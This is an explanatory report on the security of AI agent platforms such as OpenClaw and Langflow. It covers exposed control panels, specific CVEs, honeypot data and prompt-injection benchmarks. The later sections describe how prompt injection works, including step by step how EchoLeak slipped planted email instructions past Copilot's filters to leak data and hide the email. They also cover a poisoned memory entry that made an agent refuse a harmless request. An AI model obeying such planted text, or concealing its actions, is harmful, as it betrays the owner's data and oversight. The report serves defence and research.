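# AI agent software and state hackers: does it give intruders more ways in?

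## What is agent software, and what would it mean for it to widen the attack surface?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as running commands or sending email, to reach a goal set by a person. Agent platforms are the software people use to build or run agents. Until late 2025, the users of these platforms were mostly software developers. Since then, personal assistants such as OpenClaw have brought agents onto home computers, office laptops and company servers, often with access to the owner's files, mailbox and passwords.

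Many security researchers believe this software also gives intruders, including patient and well-funded government hackers, more ways into networks. Whether they are right depends on how the software works, what "more ways in" means, and who the intruder is.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The agent platform lets it do such things, which is why *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) calls OpenClaw "an agentic harness". The harness consists of instructions for splitting a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory. The user picks the model separately.

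Suppose the owner of a small firm texts her agent over WhatsApp and asks it to find a supplier's last invoice and query the price. The platform converts the message into a common format and passes it to the component that coordinates the work, which *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) calls the runtime. The runtime assembles one long text for the model, containing standing instructions, notes from memory, the recent conversation, a description of the available tools and the new request. The model's reply is also text, but it can be a request to use a tool, such as searching the mailbox for the supplier's name. Ordinary program code then carries out the search, adds the emails it finds to the long text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next reply can request another action, such as opening the attachment, drafting a reply or sending it, and the cycle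 repeats until the job is finished. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent platforms, describes this as a loop of observing, thinking and acting, and notes that OpenClaw's default settings put no limit on the number of rounds.

Security depends heavily on whose permissions the program code runs with. In OpenClaw, it typically runs with all the permissions of the owner's main login. The platform can ask the owner to confirm a command before running it, but the owner can turn this off, and Li and colleagues, citing an assessment by Microsoft, report that most users do. Another weakness is that the owner's request and the supplier's mail reach the model in the same stream of text, with no firm barrier between instructions and material to read.

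The platform also has to store whatever the agent will need later, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. OpenClaw does much of this in plain text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an explainer from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists separate files for the user, the agent's identity, rules for its behaviour, its tools, and when and how it should connect to other applications. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files. Anyone else who edits them changes the agent's later behaviour as well as its current behaviour.

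### Assistants, coding agents, workflow builders and their add-ons

Li and colleagues define an autonomous agent strictly, as software that keeps a lasting memory, plans several steps ahead, uses outside tools, and acts without approval for each step. Some products that matter here meet only part of that definition. This makes little difference to an intruder, because a server that holds the keys to twenty other services is worth entering whether a model or a fixed script decides when to use those keys.

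Personal assistants such as OpenClaw run almost constantly on a machine controlled by their owner, who talks to them through a chat app. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work in a programmer's command line, where they read and change source code and run programs. They often run within reach of the credentials a company uses to publish its software. Workflow builders such as Langflow and n8n let users lay out a chain of steps on a web page, including steps that call a model. A server then runs the chain on a schedule or whenever someone submits a form. Colleagues often share one server, which stores a login for each service their chains use.

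A market for add-ons, including connectors and skills, has grown around these platforms. Connectors link an agent to another service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic published in 2024 so that a connector written once would work with many agents. Skills are downloadable add-ons that give an agent a new ability. Wang and colleagues divide a typical skill into a description that the agent uses to find it, instructions in ordinary language, and supporting material that can include runnable scripts. OpenClaw users get skills from ClawHub, an open marketplace that had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026. Connectors and skills can share an agent's permissions, though they are not agents themselves.

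### OpenClaw, from weekend project to foundation

Researchers have studied OpenClaw more closely than any other agent platform, so its history matters for interpreting their findings. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had earlier founded a software company, released it in November 2025. It became known as Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's model Claude. When Anthropic raised trademark concerns in late January 2026, he renamed it Moltbot, and a few days later OpenClaw. The skill system, the marketplace and large numbers of users all arrived at the same time.

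Li and colleagues count 60,000 new stars for OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days, 250,829 in all by 3 March, and more than 360,000 by late April. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so it shows interest rather than use. Their figure of over three million monthly users is better evidence of use, as is Gordon's account of nearly 1,000 people queuing outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen to have engineers install the program on their laptops. In mid-2026, OpenClaw announced that 4.5 million "new claws" were appearing every week, but it did not define a claw. If a claw were a person, that number would be hard to reconcile with three million monthly users a few months earlier. Much of it may come from copies that people start and soon discard.

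In February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI and promised to move the project to a foundation. He wrote in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that his next aim was an agent "that even my mum can use", which would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. OpenAI is one of its major donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

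At the end of August, OpenClaw released version 2.0, with more than 16,000 merged code changes. According to TechSpot, that is roughly half of all the changes the project had ever merged. Another release, *v2026.10.1*, followed in October. Version 2.0 still leaves the sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, off by default. Security measurements from the spring of 2026 therefore describe a program that has since changed a great deal, though perhaps less in its default settings than in its code.

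Microsoft has built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's code. The electronics makers Xiaomi and LG have also built assistants on it, according to *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a retrospective on the Spanish technology site Xataka, which also lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies with rival agents. A flaw in OpenClaw's shared code may turn up in the products built on it, but a flaw in OpenClaw's own set-up may not.

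### What an attack surface measures

In everyday use, "attack surface" means all the points at which an outsider can try to enter a system. A bare count of such points is a poor guide, because a locked side door to a broom cupboard would weigh as much as an open gate. The computer scientists Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing proposed a better measure in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). They looked at the ways in which data can pass between a system and its surroundings, and sorted them into methods (functions that outsiders can call), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). Each contributes a ratio:

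contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Manadhata and Wing estimated a method's damage potential from the privileges it runs with, and the effort needed to attack it from the access rights required to call it. A method that runs with an administrator's privileges and answers callers who have not logged in adds a great deal to the attack surface, while one that runs with few privileges and answers only administrators adds almost nothing. Adding up the ratios of damage potential to effort within each class gives three totals, so one program can have a larger surface than another in its methods but a smaller one in its files. They cautioned that a large surface does not prove that a program has many flaws, but means that any flaws it has will tend to take less effort to exploit or do more damage.

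OpenClaw's gateway, the component that accepts connections, illustrates the ratio well. By default it listens only to the machine it runs on. If a careless setting opens it to the internet, the potential damage stays the same, but reaching the gateway takes much less effort. The ratio fits incoming email less well. Anyone can send an email without any access rights, but whether a sentence in it will influence the model is a matter of probability, which a measure based on access rights doesn't account for.

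"Agents widen the attack surface" can mean that intruders have more entry points than before, that they gain more by getting through one, or that some entry points are of a kind older software did not have. People who use the phrase often mean all three, but one can be true without the others. A company that installs a workflow builder has another server to patch, which is a familiar kind of entry point. An assistant with access to mail, calendar and bank accounts may open no new connection to the internet and still let an intruder with one password reach far more. A coding agent that reads public web pages on an otherwise well-guarded laptop takes in text that could steer it, and firewalls were not designed to detect this.

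Each kind of widening needs different evidence. Counts of reachable copies and known flaws help show whether there are more entry points. What an intruder gains from an entry point depends on the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read, change or send with its permissions and passwords. To show that a new kind of entry matters, researchers need evidence that planted text works against agents in ordinary use, not just in a laboratory. Reach looks the hardest of the three to remove by design. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that the access that makes such an agent interesting also makes it dangerous.

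### A rough accounting

Manadhata and Wing's measure describes one program. Judging what agents do for intruders in general calls for something that covers a whole population of machines, and a simple product will serve:

expected access = number of reachable systems × chance that each is compromised × value of its reach

The chance is for a fixed period, such as a year, and the value is what the reach is worth to a particular intruder. No one knows any of these terms well. Even for the first term, published counts of OpenClaw copies open to the internet range from 42,000 in Xataka to more than 500,000 in Li and colleagues, and a state actor can also reach machines that no internet scan will show. The formula is still useful for separating findings that headlines combine, because a large count doesn't measure value and an alarming demonstration doesn't show how many systems it would work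 on.

Multiplying the average chance of compromise by the average value of the reach is accurate only if the two are unrelated. They probably are related, since organisations with more to lose tend to have better security. Take an invented population of 900 home machines, each with a 20% chance of compromise and a value of 1, and 100 office servers, each with a 2% chance and a value of 50. Adding the two groups gives an expected access of 180 + 100 = 280. The averages across all 1,000 machines are 18.2% and 5.9, and multiplying these by 1,000 gives about 1,074, nearly four times too much. The same error occurs in estimates that combine hobbyists' chance of compromise with the value of corporations' reach.

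The sum must also count only what intruders could not already get. If an intruder could already enter a company through an unpatched VPN gateway, an agent on the same network adds only what the intruder could not have gained through the gateway.

### Tool, target, or hijacked helper

News reports tend to use "AI hacking" for several different kinds of event. One is an intruder using an agent as a tool. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which, by its account, a Chinese state group used Claude to carry out much of the work. Such a campaign can target organizations even if they have no agent software. Agents used this way may raise the chance of compromise for every kind of system, but they do not add an entry point to anyone's network.

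An agent platform can also be the target. An outsider might find a flaw in the server or guess its password, and the AI model may play no part in the break-in. In that case the platform is like any other software with bugs, and defenders can use the methods they already have.

An intruder can also turn a victim's own agent against its owner. The agent then works as designed and uses permissions the owner granted, but follows someone else's instructions. Krebs on Security (2026), a site that covers computer crime, described this kind of risk when it wrote that agents blur the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". Steinberger seems to plan for it. He told an Austrian magazine, trend's *Chancen der KI*, that he gives his private agents a lot of freedom, but that at work a "guardian" agent requires each agent to justify actions such as sending files.

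One intrusion can involve more than one of these. For example, an intruder who enters with a stolen password may then find an agent on the network and use it. The agent adds to what the intruder gains, even though it wasn't the way in.

### What state actors want, and how anyone knows who they are

A state actor is a hacking group that works for a government or under its direction. The value term in the accounting depends heavily on what the group wants. Many want to read a ministry's or company's correspondence for years without anyone noticing. Others want a foothold, which is lasting initial access they can use to move further, and they hold it in reserve. American agencies warned in February 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had entered critical infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis, and had kept some of that access for at least five years. North Korean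 groups steal money, and the FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

The value of the same agent differs greatly between these groups. A hobbyist's assistant with the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet may interest a thief but not a spy. An assistant on the laptop of a diplomat's aide would be very valuable to a spy. For a group that wants to be able to switch off a water utility, an agent's access to mail is of little use unless it leads towards the control systems.

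Attribution, the judgement about who was behind an intrusion, usually starts with security firms. They group incidents that share servers, malicious code, working hours, habits or choice of victims, and name each group. Microsoft ends its names for Chinese groups in "Typhoon" and for Russian ones in "Blizzard". Other firms group incidents differently, so one group can have several names. Linking a group to a government is harder. Analysts look at the operators' mistakes and at who stood to gain, and governments also draw on intelligence that they seldom publish. Intruders also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it.

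When a flaw in an agent platform is public and many people exploit it in the same way, a state group that does the same is hard to distinguish from criminals. Attribution can also take months or years, and personal agents have been widely used for only about a year. The small number of attacks attributed to states is therefore weak evidence that states aren't targeting these platforms. Nor should an unattributed break-in be counted as evidence of state involvement.

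## How do ordinary software flaws in agent platforms let intruders in?

Intruders can often get into an agent platform without involving the AI model. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a case from 25 January 2026 in which a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet. A control panel is the web page where an owner sets up the agent, reads its past conversations and manages its keys to other services. According to Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026), the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used unprotected panels to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, credentials for Telegram and Slack, and conversation histories.

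### Four recurring faults

Four faults recur in the published reports: control panels that anyone can reach, missing or weak logins, trust in anything that comes from the owner's machine or browser, and features that run code by design. All of them are older than AI agents, and SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, a study of exposed OpenClaw copies, says that "Agentic AI does not create new classes of vulnerability."

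Researchers disagree about whether OpenClaw's panel is open to the internet by default. SecurityScorecard says that a new installation listens on every network connection, while Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* says that it listens only to its own machine. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security firm Bitsight, describes a set-up menu that offers both choices, and warnings that appear when someone opens the panel from another machine, which fits Censys' account better. Many owners want to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rent a cheap cloud server, pick the open setting and work around the warnings. Langflow's makers, by contrast, designed it to run as an internet service so that outsiders could try a workflow without installing anything, according to Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a study by the security firm VulnCheck.

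Some agent platforms have not required a login. Until the end of January 2026, an owner could run OpenClaw's gateway without a password. The next release required a password or token, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Langflow has a function that checks whether a user's program code is valid, and until March 2025 anyone could use it without logging in. A GitHub user had reported the danger in July 2023. According to Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291*, a contributor proposed a fix in November 2024, but the project abandoned it because it would have broken existing features.

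An agent platform that requires a login can still let intruders in if it trusts the wrong connections. OpenClaw approved connections from its own machine without further checks, which is reasonable on a laptop. On a web server, however, owners often put the panel behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. O'Reilly explained that because the proxy runs on the same machine, every visitor looks local. Browsers create a similar problem. An owner's browser runs code from every website the owner visits, but it also holds proof that the owner has logged in and can reach programs on the owner's machine or office network.

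The last fault is hard to separate from the product's purpose, because people install agent platforms to run code and commands. An intruder who gets past the login often needs no second flaw to run their own commands on someone else's machine, which is called remote code execution. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the damage potential is high from the start, and the login accounts for most of the effort an attack takes.

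### One click in OpenClaw

The best-known OpenClaw flaw, listed in a public catalogue of flaws as CVE-2026-25253, combines misplaced trust with a feature that runs commands. OpenClaw's panel runs in the owner's browser and connects to the gateway with a token, a secret string that serves as a password. The browser stores the token so the owner doesn't have to enter it each time.

A web link to the panel could include a gateway address. The panel accepted that address without checking it, then connected and sent the stored token as soon as the page opened, as Steinberger explained in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026). An attacker could therefore create a link that named their own server as the gateway, and an owner who clicked it would send the attacker the token. The attacker could then use the token on the real gateway to loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands.

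GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that the attack works even against a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine, because the owner's browser, already inside the firewall, starts the connection. Blocking incoming traffic therefore offers little protection, and owners who had followed the advice to keep OpenClaw off the internet were still at risk.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) tells how the security firm's audit of the code turned up one weakness and a researcher combined it with another. OpenClaw released a fix on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published its account. The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity. In the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted on 3 February that a demonstration of the attack existed, but it did not list active exploitation.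 CISA also judged that attackers could not automate the attack, presumably because someone has to click.

### Three weak settings in Langflow

Obsidian Security found a flaw in Langflow, CVE-2025-34291, that attackers can also exploit through the browser, but only by combining three weaknesses. Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading another site's replies. By default, Langflow let any website read its replies, even to requests that carried a user's login.

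That alone did little harm, because browsers did not send Langflow's main login cookie, the small piece of data that identifies a user, with such requests from other sites. But they did send a second cookie, which renewed expired logins and stayed valid for up to a week. The renewal function accepted this cookie as its only proof of identity and did not check that the request came from Langflow's own pages. The third weakness was the old code-checking function, which had required a login since March 2025 but still ran the code it received.

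In an attack, a user who has recently logged in to Langflow visits a malicious web page. The page sends Langflow a request to renew the login, and the browser attaches the cookie. The page reads the new login from the reply and uses it to send code to the checking function. This takes a few seconds, and the user notices nothing. The attack can also reach a Langflow server inside a company network, because the requests come from an employee's browser. Langflow encrypts the keys it stores for other services, but an intruder who controls the server can easily decrypt them.

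Obsidian Security reported the flaw on 29 July 2025. In September, Langflow added settings that let administrators fix it, but left the defaults unchanged, apparently because stricter ones might have broken some installations. When Obsidian published its findings on 5 December, the newest version was still vulnerable by default. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-49321 · Langflow · Langflow* (2025) lists all versions before 1.7.0 as affected. VulnCheck had evidence of real attacks by 23 January 2026. The March 2025 repair had restricted the code-checking function to logged-in users without changing what the function did, so anyone who could steal a login could still exploit the old flaw.

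### How many copies are exposed?

An exposed instance is a running copy of a program that anyone on the internet can reach. Security firms find them by scanning the internet for signs such as a page title or icon. The early counts of exposed OpenClaw instances come from Modat, Censys, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported SecurityScorecard's first snapshot, and The Register reported a much higher one in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. Two later Censys counts come second-hand, one from the blog longform.social and the other from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Axios report.

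| Date in 2026 | Source | What the firm counted | OpenClaw copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Modat | Web control panels | 635 |
| 31 January | Censys | Pages with a matching title | 21,639, up from about 1,000 in under a week |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz, for Bitsight | Distinct copies over daily scans of OpenClaw's usual port | Over 30,000 |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine, on SecurityScorecard | Pages with a matching icon | 40,214, on 28,663 network addresses |
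| Later in February | The Register, on SecurityScorecard | Exposed instances | Over 135,000 |
| 31 March | longform.social, on Censys | Signatures in the server's replies | 63,070 |
| October | ClawBeat, on Censys | Control panels | Over 54,000 |

Some of the difference between the counts reflects real growth. Cruz's daily scans showed a 177% rise from 27 to 28 January alone. But his total includes every copy seen over nearly two weeks, even those that were switched off after an afternoon, whereas Censys' first figure covers a single date.

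The way a scan recognizes copies affects the count at least as much. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 copies by page title and, within about a day, 40,214 by icon. Only 23,505 of these showed an active control panel. Censys' January search used the titles with OpenClaw's two earlier names and would have missed copies that already carried the new one. Counts of copies also exceed counts of addresses, because several copies can share an address. SecurityScorecard's data need some caution because its breakdown of copies by hosting company adds up to more than 150%.

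Censys' three figures are the best guide to the trend, though its search method changed after January. The number of exposed copies of OpenClaw roughly tripled by the end of March and was somewhat lower by October. All of these scans found far fewer than the 500,000 that Li and colleagues give, but they miss copies behind private tunnels or company firewalls. In January, Modat found 1,487 installations through the installations' own network announcements, and only 88 of them were reachable from the internet.

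Censys's October figures show nearly 268,000 exposed systems running 44 AI products, 63% more than nine months earlier. The workflow builder n8n accounted for almost 114,000 of them, more than twice as many as OpenClaw.

### Exposed, vulnerable, compromised

An exposed copy can still be closed to strangers. Censys noted that most of the OpenClaw panels it found required a token. A vulnerable copy runs a version with a known flaw or has an unsafe setting, and a compromised copy has been entered by an intruder. News reports on the OpenClaw counts often conflate these three categories.

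In its first snapshot, SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 instances as vulnerable to remote code execution. It listed three serious flaws: CVE-2026-25253, which works only if the owner opens a malicious link; a fault in how the Mac application handles project paths; and a way to escape the isolated area where an agent can run commands. As SecurityScorecard describes them, none appears to let a stranger take over a panel just by finding it in a scan. The count of exposed instances also doesn't measure how many copies are vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, because that flaw affects copies that scans can't detect.

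There is even less evidence that intruders have compromised these instances. The first snapshot linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, and a later update of the same study raised the figure to 53,300. According to SecurityScorecard, a link means that the organisation hosting the instance appears in records of past breaches, so neither figure counts OpenClaw break-ins. The firm also matched some addresses to infrastructure that state groups such as Russia's APT28 had used before. It cautioned that this was "not proof of direct operation", and many customers can rent the same server over the years.

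### What happened to Langflow

Better evidence of actual attacks comes from decoys, which are machines that researchers put online to attract intruders. Cruz quotes the operators of an OpenClaw decoy who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the model with planted instructions, but the more skilled ones "skipped the AI entirely" and targeted the gateway's login and commands. A contributor to SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, ran a decoy that logged only 52 requests for files belonging to AI tools, including OpenClaw, in the roughly five weeks between 10 March and 13 April.

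By 11 August 2026, VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities included twelve Langflow flaws, up from one before 2026. The list covers catalogued flaws with evidence of real attacks. The first Langflow entry was the unprotected code-checking function. The additions include more faults that let outsiders run code, another missing login and two flaws in the handling of file locations. The US government's equivalent list, kept by CISA, had only six of the twelve. CISA added CVE-2025-34291 almost four months after VulnCheck did, so defenders who waited for its list would have started late.

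Reiter and colleagues also ran real, deliberately vulnerable copies of Langflow and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through three of the twelve flaws. The count shows that intruders had working attacks and used them often. It doesn't measure how many companies fell victim, since automated tools can hit the same decoy repeatedly.

The researchers followed two of the intruders closely. One used a flaw in how Langflow handles uploaded files to take over a decoy on 20 May, eight days after the decoy went online. Over the following days the intruder installed relays for network traffic, a remote-control program and a tool that collects passwords and keys. On 30 May the collection tool ran for about 20 seconds and sent what it found to an outside server. The decoy was still in contact with the intruder's command channel on 8 June.

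The second intruder got in on 22 April through a flaw in the code-checking function that Langflow had fixed more than a year earlier. The intruder returned in May to set up hidden connections and start mining cryptocurrency. In June, the intruder switched off the machine's audit log, used a second Langflow flaw to plant another program, scanned for new targets and logged in to a different computer. Reiter and colleagues judged that both intruders wanted money. But a spy could use the same openings, and the second intruder kept access for two months, long enough to begin most kinds of espionage.

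Attacks can also start very soon after a flaw becomes public. On 17 March 2026, Langflow's developers published an advisory on CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in a function that lets visitors run a shared workflow without logging in. A visitor could submit their own version of the workflow containing their own code, and the server would run it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the security firm set up decoys within hours and saw the first attempt about 20 hours after the advisory. No attack code was public yet, so the attackers had probably worked from the advisory's description. Less than five hours after the first attempt, one of them was extracting passwords and keys.

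Sysdig's decoys could record only attacks on themselves, so earlier attacks may have hit other servers. But the early wave was small. Sysdig saw six source addresses in 48 hours and thought four of them probably belonged to one operator. It also infers that many copies of Langflow are exposed from the project's 145,000 GitHub stars, though stars measure interest rather than exposed servers. VulnCheck's scans found only hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet.

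### Do updates and safer defaults solve the problem?

Because these flaws are ordinary, developers can fix them with ordinary methods, and they have fixed many. OpenClaw's developers removed the option to run it without a login, and Langflow's planned stricter browser settings for version 1.7. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits finished an audit in September 2026 that confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw. The firm rated two as high in severity and none as critical, and OpenClaw's developers fixed all those they could act on.

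A fix protects only the users who install it. In early February, SecurityScorecard found that 22% of active OpenClaw panels carried the program's newest name, which was introduced at about the same time as the fix for CVE-2026-25253. The firm concluded that most of the other 78% were vulnerable, but it relied on the name each panel displayed and didn't check version numbers, and the fix had been out for little more than a week. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, a scan from 3 February, had put the share with the new name at 8.8%. The two scans differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that the newer version was spreading quickly, through updates, new installations or both.

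When an agent platform grows quickly, the number of vulnerable systems can rise even as others are repaired. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the firm's Jeremy Turner said that the number of exposed systems usually falls after the first scan for a flaw, but that with OpenClaw it rose as more people installed the program. Between the firm's first snapshot and a later update, the instances it flagged for remote code execution fell from about 45% to 35% of the addresses it had found, but their number rose from 12,812 to about 15,200.

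In October 2026, Censys found nearly 114,000 copies of n8n exposed to the internet and classed roughly 77,000 of them, about two-thirds, as running critically vulnerable versions. Many may belong to hobbyists or be forgotten on rented servers, and some may have settings that block an attack. But a state group targeting a particular ministry or supplier needs only that organisation to be slow to patch. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days, so attackers who are ready within a day have nearly three weeks to look for unpatched systems.

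Safer defaults would protect owners who never change the settings, but they often make the product less convenient. OpenClaw 2.0 leaves its sandbox off and, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), also stores credentials unencrypted. Features that run code are even harder to make safe, because users want them. In December 2025, Obsidian Security reported that Langflow was building a sandbox for its code-checking function and hoped this would finally remove the risk. Three months later, attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in a different Langflow function that ran visitors' code without a sandbox.

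## Can an intruder take control of an agent through what it reads?

In the break-ins described so far, intruders got past a weak login or found no login. An intruder can also plant text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the agent may follow that text as if its owner had written it. This attack, called prompt injection, can work even on an agent with a strong password and no unpatched flaws.

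### Why models follow strangers' instructions

The model receives the owner's request and whatever the agent has fetched as one text, and all of it can affect the reply. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give more weight to the owner's part. This makes a model less likely to follow an intruder's instructions in the fetched text, but it still might, because it processes the markers as input like everything else.

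The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the website runs it (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the website's own command and the visitor's data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, and it is useful because it follows instructions written in ordinary language.

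Suppose the business owner's agent is looking for a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's email also contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the owner's last ten invoices. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the owner doesn't see it. After the agent fetches the email, the model may issue a request to forward the invoices, and the platform sends them because the request looks just like one the owner wanted. A rule against following any instruction in an email would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from putting an order number in the subject line when the supplier asks for one.

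Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. An intruder usually has no access to the victim's chat window and has to reach the agent through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into the chat seldom worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

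### Three conditions for theft, and the effect of memory

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Taking away any one of these prevents the theft. The last is easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data just by loading a web image whose address contains it. A tool for handling email can meet all three conditions by itself, and connectors make it easy to combine them by accident.

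These conditions apply to theft. Planted text can do other damage even when the agent has no way to send data out, for example by making it delete files or add a flaw to a company's source code.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (January 2026) adds persistent memory as a fourth condition. Text planted in the notes an agent keeps between conversations can affect the agent's behaviour weeks later. The security firm wrote that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, skills and the owner in the same way, with no levels of trust and no expiry date. The firm sells protection against such attacks, but academic researchers have shown the effect too. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues planted an invented rule in OpenClaw's memory, and in later sessions the agent cited the rule to refuse a harmless request.

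Memory lets an attack meet Willison's three conditions at different times, though it isn't a condition itself, because an attacker can steal data without poisoning the agent's memory. A careful owner might let an agent browse the web on Monday without access to private files, then have it work with those files and outgoing mail on Tuesday without reading anything from outside. Monday's web pages can influence what the agent does on Tuesday only if it has memory.

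### From an email to a leak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case of planted text leading to data loss. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and it can read whatever mail and files its user can. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*.

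The attacker sent an employee an email that contained no malicious program and read like a routine business request. Microsoft had a filter for instructions aimed at Copilot, but this email appeared to address the human recipient, and the filter let it through. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and files and retrieved the attacker's email along with genuine documents. It followed the email's hidden instructions and put sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer.

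Microsoft had two more safeguards against this kind of leak. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The program that displayed the answer loaded images automatically, but only from approved sites. One of these was a Teams service that fetched material from any address it was given, so the attacker routed the image request through it. The request reached the attacker's server with the company's data in the address. The employee saw at most a broken image, and the attacker had also instructed Copilot in the email not to mention that email.

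Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and said there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" attack of its kind, in the sense that it worked on a real product, though there were no known victims. Willison lists fourteen earlier demonstrations of data theft through AI products, starting in April 2023. He says the companies fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Such fixes leave the model just as easy to mislead, and when owners combine tools from different makers, no single company can block every route.

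Researchers were still finding ways to hijack agents a year later. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes attacks that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory. In another, the security firm Manifold Security showed that any extension in a user's browser could take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, by faking a mouse click. The assistant didn't check whether a person had clicked, so a fake click could start one of its built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking", the assistant did this silently. The attack required a malicious extension on the victim's computer but no planted text, and has more in common with the misplaced trust in OpenClaw's control panel than with EchoLeak.

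### How often attacks succeed

Researchers measure how well agents resist by giving them a legitimate task, planting an attack in something they read and counting how often it works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

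Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound, because contestants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much. But the rates also average skilled attempts with unskilled ones, so an expert with the same information would probably do better.

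*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested agent software rather than comparing models. In 14,560 runs, 5.6% of attacks fully succeeded, 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal, and 21.6% got the planted text to the model but achieved none of their aims. Scoring the same runs a second way barely changed the rate of full success (5.3%) but raised partial success from 2.0% to 7.3%. Rates from different studies can therefore differ simply because researchers scored borderline cases differently. Tests are also moving closer to real use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has set up a three-week prize contest for attacks on agent products that people already use.

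Newer models resist these attacks better. For its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested models with 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and developers don't publish their results in the same form. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI gave only one score for GPT-5.5, which measured resistance to attacks OpenAI already knew about.

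### What changes when an attacker can keep trying

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

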